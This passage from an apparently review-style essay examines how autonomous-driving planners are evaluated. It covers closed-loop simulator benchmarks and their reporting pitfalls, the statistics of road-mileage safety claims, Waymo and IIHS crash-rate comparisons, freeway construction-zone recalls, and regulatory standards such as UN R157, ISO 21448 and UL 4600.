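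The sixteen planners in Look also rank very differently on two simulators. The rank correlation between their scores on nuPlan's Val14 scenarios, with replayed traffic, and on HUGSIM is only 0.09, and the best planner on HUGSIM comes tenth on nuPlan. One reason is that nuPlan penalises cutting corners through the oncoming lane and HUGSIM does not. On nuPlan, the planners also received a map and the true positions of other road users, which made their task easier.

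The effect of a missing baseline is clearest on NavSafe-∞, which tests end-to-end planners in realistic closed-loop simulations. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) describes its 280 safety-critical scenarios, which come from real driving logs and cover 28 kinds of event. Gao and colleagues cite its main result, that the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of cases and a rule-based planner in 81%. Without the rule-based result, readers could assume that 62% was close to the best possible. If the rule-based planner received true positions, as PDM-Closed does, part of the gap comes from perception rather than planning.

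*Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* reports that a new way of choosing among candidate plans raised one planner's success rate on NavSafe-∞ from 29.40% to 31.07%, a gain of fewer than five of the 280 scenarios.

### Planners that fit one simulator

A planner can also score well because it has learned patterns specific to one simulator. *PlanT 2.0* alters its planner's inputs to expose biases of this kind in CARLA. Gao and colleagues left CARLA out of their study because its game-engine images and small number of scripted scenes let a planner overfit.

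Fail2Drive tests for this by pairing familiar CARLA routes with changed versions of them, for example with an obstacle that planners have not seen before. According to *AutoAgent0* (2026), the performance of seven planners fell by 16.3% on average on the changed routes. The table gives some of the success rates it reports.

| Planner | Familiar routes | Changed routes |
|---|---|---|
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% |
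| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TF++ | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| AlignDrive | 75.7% | 62.7% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% |

SimLingo outperforms TF++, AlignDrive and HiP-AD on familiar routes but does worse than all three on the changed routes. Someone relying on an ordinary CARLA benchmark would therefore have picked the wrong model as the best of the four at handling new situations.

Both sets of routes still use CARLA's streets and images. Testing the same planners on realistic images would be inconclusive, since they would fail partly because they were not trained on such images. Theodoridis and colleagues make the same point about models trained on real images and tested in CARLA.

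### Scenarios that researchers build themselves

Many planners never run on a shared benchmark. Papers on reinforcement learning often use SUMO or highway-env, a small open-source simulator that represents vehicles as rectangles on simple motorways, merges and roundabouts. Both are fast enough for the millions of steps this training needs. Researchers usually set the traffic density, the behaviour of the other cars, the length of a run and the definition of success themselves.

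These settings can affect results more than the choice of planner does. Suppose a planner has a 1% chance of crashing each time it meets another car. A paper whose runs each include 5 such meetings could report that the planner finishes 0.99⁵ ≈ 95% of runs without a crash, while a paper whose runs include 20 could report 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% for the same planner.

*WZPlanner* (2026), a paper on driving through roadworks, is a careful example of this kind of work. It tests each method on 76 scenarios built for the study in CARLA, each run in clear daylight, fog at dusk and a storm at night, for a total of 228 routes per method. It counts every planner failure and repeats a run only if the simulator itself crashed.

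The comparison covers the 211 of 228 routes that had valid results for all four methods. The 17 missing routes all come from one town and make up more than a third of the 48 routes planned there. The 228 routes are also less informative than their number suggests, because each layout appears three times, and a planner that misreads the cones in daylight will probably misread them in fog. SimLingo had the highest success rate, but another planner had the highest driving score.

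*Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) handles repeated runs well. It tests each trained model on 60 runs in every CARLA town left out of training, then calculates confidence intervals from the differences between separately trained models. Five trained models would therefore give a sample size of five, not 300.

Self-built scenarios are most useful when they test something the shared benchmarks do not. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) changes one detail of a scene, such as the width of a gap, in steps to find the point at which a planner makes the wrong decision. BridgeDrive had the fourth-highest CARLA driving score, 71.8, but chose correctly between stopping and continuing only 26% of the time, the lowest share of any driving model. TF++ stopped at every gap that was too narrow but had the lowest driving score, 59.5.

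### What a report has to state

When groups use the same protocol, their results can agree closely. Three groups ran UniAD on HUGSIM's 436 scenarios and got 31.2, 31.0 and 32.0. To make this possible, a report on a closed-loop test should state:

- The version of the benchmark, the list of scenarios and every change to the code, including bug fixes.
- The model's cameras and route information, the controller and the length of the plan it receives. Cutting DrivoR's plans from four seconds to three raised its HUGSIM score by 3.7 points, and moving the cameras to their training positions lowered it by 3.2.
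- What ends a run, how each infraction counts, and whether a software crash scores zero or leads to another attempt.
- The number of training runs and simulation runs, the spread between them and the result on every route, so that others can compare planners route by route.
- The scores of a simple hand-written planner and of the replayed human drive on the same scenarios.
- The success rate for each manoeuvre, which Gao and colleagues recommend reporting beside the overall score.
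- Whether the developers used the benchmark while they were designing the model, and its score on at least one simulator that they did not use.

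## Evidence from public roads

Simulators approximate road driving, so the best way to check one is to run the same event in traffic and in the simulator and compare the results. Road driving also provides evidence on its own, but only when there is a great deal of it.

### The same event on the road and in simulation

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, made this comparison at the chip maker Nvidia. They picked 138 events at junctions and 75 on curvy roads from logs of an end-to-end model driving on real roads. For each event, a simulator replayed two seconds of the log and then let the same model drive for eight seconds through a reconstruction of the scene. The correlation between the real and simulated drives was above 0.9 for both the distance to the nearest other vehicle and the average distance from the centre of the lane.

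Much of the correlation may come from differences between junctions, because both drives of an event start in the same position among the same traffic. The nearest vehicle is far away in both drives at an empty junction and close in both at a crowded one. A simulator could therefore score well without reproducing the driving model's mistakes. The comparison also involves only one driving model, so it does not show whether the simulator would rank two models in the same order as road tests would.

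Luo and colleagues use the correlation for a narrower purpose, which is to estimate an average on the road from fewer road tests. Call the road measurement F and the simulated one G. Suppose n events have both and k more have only the simulated one. The estimate is

average = (1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) Σ βG′ⱼ

where β sets how much weight the simulator gets. The second sum is the simulator's average over many events, and the first corrects it using the events that have both measurements. The simulator does not have to be accurate. If it always places the nearest car two metres too far away, the error cancels out. With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

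(1/n)(1 − k/(k+n)·ρ²)·Var(F)

where ρ is the correlation between F and G. With road tests alone it would be Var(F)/n. If ρ² is 0.5, a correlation of about 0.71, and k is much larger than n, the bracket is close to one half, so about half the road tests give the same precision. With 100 paired events and 1,000 simulated ones the bracket is 0.545, and the 100 pairs do the work of about 183 road tests. A perfect correlation would make every simulated event worth as much as a real one.

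In Nvidia's junction events, the method cut the variance of the estimated average distance to the nearest vehicle by 82.9%, so the 138 paired events gave an estimate as precise as 807 road events alone would have.

Luo and colleagues also calculate how to divide a budget between road testing and simulation. If a road event costs 100 times as much as a simulated one and ρ² is 0.5, the best split is ten simulated runs for every road event, which lowers the total cost of reaching a given precision by about 40%.

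The gain disappears when the simulator is poor. In a test with a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07, and 200 paired runs gave no more precision than 200 real ones. The same method can use open-loop results, which take less compute, to help estimate closed-loop ones. In nuPlan scenes with a long vehicle nearby, open-loop and closed-loop displacement error had a correlation of 0.79, and about 350 closed-loop runs combined with open-loop results gave the same precision as 715 closed-loop runs alone. For time to collision at junctions, the correlation was only 0.43.

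The method estimates averages, but safety depends mostly on rare events. If a model crashes once in a million miles, 138 paired events will almost certainly contain no crash, so nobody can use them to calculate how well simulated crashes match real ones. The formula also assumes the simulated events come from the same mix of driving as the road events, but Luo and colleagues note that developers tend to collect interesting or dangerous scenes.

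### How many miles a safety claim needs

The alternative is to drive until the crash record speaks for itself. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far that would be. Americans suffer about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving. If an autonomous vehicle had the same death rate λ, the probability of driving m miles without a death would be about

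P(no deaths) = e^(−λm)

To be 95% confident that the vehicle is at least as good as that, the probability has to fall to 5%. Solving for m gives

m = −ln(0.05)/λ = 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

which is the figure in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years.

The test distance required depends on how often the event happens. RAND gives a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical crash type that accounts for one in fifty deaths.

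| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a single event |
|---|---|---|
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Death in one rare type of crash | 0.022 | 13.7 billion |

The 275 million miles also assume that no one dies. With one death, reaching the same confidence takes 435 million miles, and with two it takes 578 million. Driving that far would show only that the vehicle's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Measuring the rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

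Software changes further increase the number of miles needed, because miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one. Waymo had driven about 171 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and 271 million by the end of June 2026. At that rate of roughly 17 million miles a month, driving 275 million miles takes about 16 months. If the count restarted with every release, no release would be likely to reach that total.

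### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes the largest body of road evidence, and its own researchers do the analysis. It reports 271.3 million "rider-only" miles through June 2026, meaning miles without a human driver, with or without passengers. Over that distance, its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, compared with 3.77 for the human benchmark. That is 82% fewer, or about 182 crashes compared with the 1,023 expected at the benchmark rate. The rate of crashes that set off an airbag was also 82% lower, and the rate of crashes with a serious injury or death was 95% lower.

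The Waymo crash data come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties. It covers passenger vehicles on surface streets, and Waymo's count also excludes freeways.

Three adjustments make the two sides more alike:

- *Unreported crashes.* NHTSA estimates that the police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo's researchers raise the human injury rate to match. Without this step, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. They make no such correction for airbag crashes, where the reduction is just as large.
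- *Vehicles, not crashes.* An average crash in police data involves 1.8 vehicles. The country had 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A fleet has to be compared with the second figure, or it will look almost twice as bad as it is.
- *Place.* Waymo's cars drive more in dense areas than other cars do, and dense areas have more crashes. The researchers weight the human rate in each part of a city by the share of Waymo's miles driven there.

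Adjusting the human benchmark for where a fleet drives can change the result a great deal. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving in the centre should be compared with 4.8, the human rate for that mix of driving. If the fleet's own rate is 1.0, the reduction is 64% relative to 2.8 and 79% relative to 4.8.

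| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's rate hardly changes from city to city, but the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The size of the reduction in a given city therefore depends mostly on that city's human benchmark.

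Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals by treating crashes as independent random events. With 182 crashes, this puts the overall reduction between about 79% and 85%. Waymo had only three serious crashes where the benchmark predicts 58, so the reduction in serious crashes could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Results for single cities can be even less certain. The reported reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta is 100%, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and a fleet that was no safer would have had none about 15% of the time. The intervals also leave out the uncertainty in the correction for unreported crashes, which Waymo acknowledges is hard to quantify.

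The advantage is largest where two paths cross. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 for the benchmark, and 9 with cyclists, against 65. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, nearly half of their total, against 169 for the benchmark.

Even 271 million miles are too few for Waymo to report deaths separately, so its researchers have turned to simulation. They reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because this test covers only crashes that people caused, it cannot reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

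### Analyses from outside the company

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narratives of 736 crashes involving driverless or supervised automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of them to the police, counting "maybe" as yes. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval 60% to 75%).

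Teoh and colleagues say their judgement of which crashes were reportable is subjective, but it was probably not too lenient toward Waymo, since the police were involved in only 68% of the crashes they considered reportable.

Their results for individual cities vary more than Waymo's. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes. Waymo's cars also had three reportable crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. Three crashes are too few to confirm or contradict the 86% reduction that Waymo reports for cyclists over a much longer distance.

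The two analyses also use different crash rates for human drivers. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues count 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference is probably due to location, because Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area, while Waymo's researchers give more weight to the streets where its cars drive. Overall, the two analyses still find nearly the same reduction in injury crashes, 81% and 82%, partly because Teoh and colleagues also leave out many minor Waymo crashes.

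In the IIHS data, Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in Waymo's 50 million miles, but this is weak evidence of a lower fatal crash rate. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would average about 1.1 in 50 million miles and would have none a third of the time. Showing that Waymo's rate is no higher than human drivers' would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash, half of RAND's figure. The figures differ because Teoh and colleagues count every vehicle involved in a fatal crash on surface streets, while RAND counts deaths on all roads.

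*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the types of crashes that driverless and human-driven cars have, rather than how often they crash, so it does not need mileage data. It can therefore include companies that do not publish their mileage, though Waymo still accounts for most of the driverless crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, such as by turning left in front of an oncoming car, was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human-driven ones. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car was about eight times as likely to be hit from behind as to hit the vehicle in front.

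Jang also found three problems in the federal data. Waymo and its former rival Cruise coded driverless operation differently, so a seemingly correct filter for driverless cars selects only Waymo's. Companies tow cars that cannot resume driving even when the damage is slight, which makes minor crashes look severe. About half of the driverless cars that crashed were empty, so fewer people could be injured. This accounts for about 42% of the gap in injury share between crashes of driverless and human-driven cars.

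Waymo answers the objection about empty seats with its airbag figures, which show the same reduction, since airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board. This is a good reply for crashes in general, but it does not show how much of the reduction in injuries comes from empty seats.

The crash narratives can also mislead because the operating companies write them. Jang used a language model to classify the narratives. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the model agreed in only seven because it tended to follow the company's account.

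Insurance claims offer evidence that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* summarises a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which property-damage claims were 88% lower and bodily-injury claims 92% lower than for human drivers. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles do not explain the advantage. The reinsurer Swiss Re led this line of work with Waymo. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that, according to the trade body NAMIC, insurers still need credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims before they can price automated miles differently.

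Teoh and colleagues also caution about the word "safe", because a car can drive better than the human average, which includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and still drive worse than a careful person.

### Failures that crash rates miss

In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars in Phoenix driving past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks six times on 11 and 19 April, and seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area driving between the cones into closed lanes on 18 May. The software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

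Waymo stopped driving on freeways, recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles and began installing a new version on 16 June. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo said that the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries. The company, which had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, also paused it outside California (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations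 of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

None of this changes the 82% figure, because it covers surface streets and a car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash count. Crash rates measure harm that has already happened, but regulators also have to respond to dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet caused any.

The events in May also show that seven cars with the same software can make the same mistake on the same day, which seven human drivers would rarely do. Waymo's confidence intervals assume that crashes are independent, so they could be too narrow if a single fault causes many crashes at once.

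The construction-zone recall was Waymo's sixth. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* lists earlier recalls for behaviour around stopped school buses, driving into flooded roads, and low-speed collisions with gates, chains and utility poles. The flooding recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. In late November, the car site Carscoops reported two more recalls, issued on the same day, one of which had no fix yet.

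Most of these faults involve scenes that are easy to describe and could be built in a simulator. Waymo's World Model can already simulate events its cars have never encountered, such as tornadoes. It is harder to know in advance which ordinary scene the software will misread and how many versions of it to run. The June update shows this, because engineers knew by then which kind of scene to test, and cars still entered a closed lane four months after freeway driving resumed.

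A single crash can also matter more than a good average crash rate. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise did not publish enough mileage to show whether its overall crash rate was good or bad.

### A service, not a planner

Waymo's record is strong evidence that its robotaxi service has fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the surface streets where it operates. Besides a learned planner, the service includes the sensors, the maps, the choice of streets and weather, the maintenance, and the staff who advise cars remotely in uncertain situations. When Waymo fixed the construction-zone fault in June, it changed the software and how its staff identify planned roadworks and help cars that enter them. A lower crash rate afterwards could come from any of these changes.

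The record also pools several software releases because, according to Waymo, smaller groups would give less certain results. Nobody outside the company can tell which network was driving during a given crash, or how much of the decision it made. The networks in Waymo's scaling study have no crash record of their own because the study tested them in simulation.

To attribute a safety improvement to the planner, a company would have to run two versions of the service that differ only in the planner, on the same streets at the same time. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction would require about 530 million miles for each version, four times the distance Waymo had driven by June. Detecting a 50% reduction would require about 70 million miles for each version. Minor contacts happen more often, so comparing them would require fewer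 miles, but a planner that reduces minor contacts does not necessarily reduce injuries.

Road evidence on this scale therefore can't show which of two published methods is better. If a new planner beats UniAD by five centimetres on nuScenes, Waymo's miles provide no evidence about that planner, even if Waymo's cars use a similar network. The evidence doesn't transfer to other companies either. Teoh and colleagues limit their conclusions to the Waymo vehicles they studied, and warn that the results may not hold in places where Waymo has yet to start driving.

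### What regulators and standards ask for

The main international documents call for an argument built from several kinds of evidence and do not specify a mileage or benchmark score that proves a vehicle safe.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways. It lets a manufacturer use simulation to check its safety concept, especially in situations that are hard to stage on a track. The manufacturer must validate the simulator for those situations by comparing its results with physical tests, and simulation cannot replace the physical tests the regulation prescribes. The paired drives in Sim2Val make this kind of comparison, but for average distances rather than crashes. The UN's broader guidelines for automated driving, the New Assessment/Test Method, combine simulation with track tests, real-world tests, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management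 and monitoring once the vehicles are in use.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera system works as designed but misreads a row of cones. The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Simulation suits known hazards, because engineers can run thousands of variations of a scene they have already thought of. It is much less useful for finding unknown hazards, which is one reason to keep collecting road data after launch.

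UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. It does not prescribe particular tests or pass marks. A developer who relies on simulation must justify trusting the simulator and check on the road whether the argument's assumptions hold. Waymo uses a safety case and judges each new release against acceptance criteria before deploying it. It later uses its crash record to check that process, but does not present the record as proof that the cars are safe enough.

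For learned models, ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for the training and test data. Abbaspour and colleagues describe how to turn these requirements into measurable targets, so that an engineer can trace a safety goal, such as detecting cyclists at night, to the recordings that support it. A displacement error on a public dataset might be included, but it would be only a small part of the evidence needed to show that the vehicle is safe.

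The United States relies heavily on oversight after deployment. Companies have to report crashes, NHTSA can investigate them and oversee recalls, and a state such as California can restrict a company's permit. But the federal order does not require companies to report how far they drive. For the companies other than Waymo whose crashes Teoh and colleagues examined, including Cruise and Amazon's Zoox, the published mileage was too limited to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report monthly mileage, separated by place and by whether a human was supervising, along with a clearer record of who or what was driving just before a crash. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars continuously.
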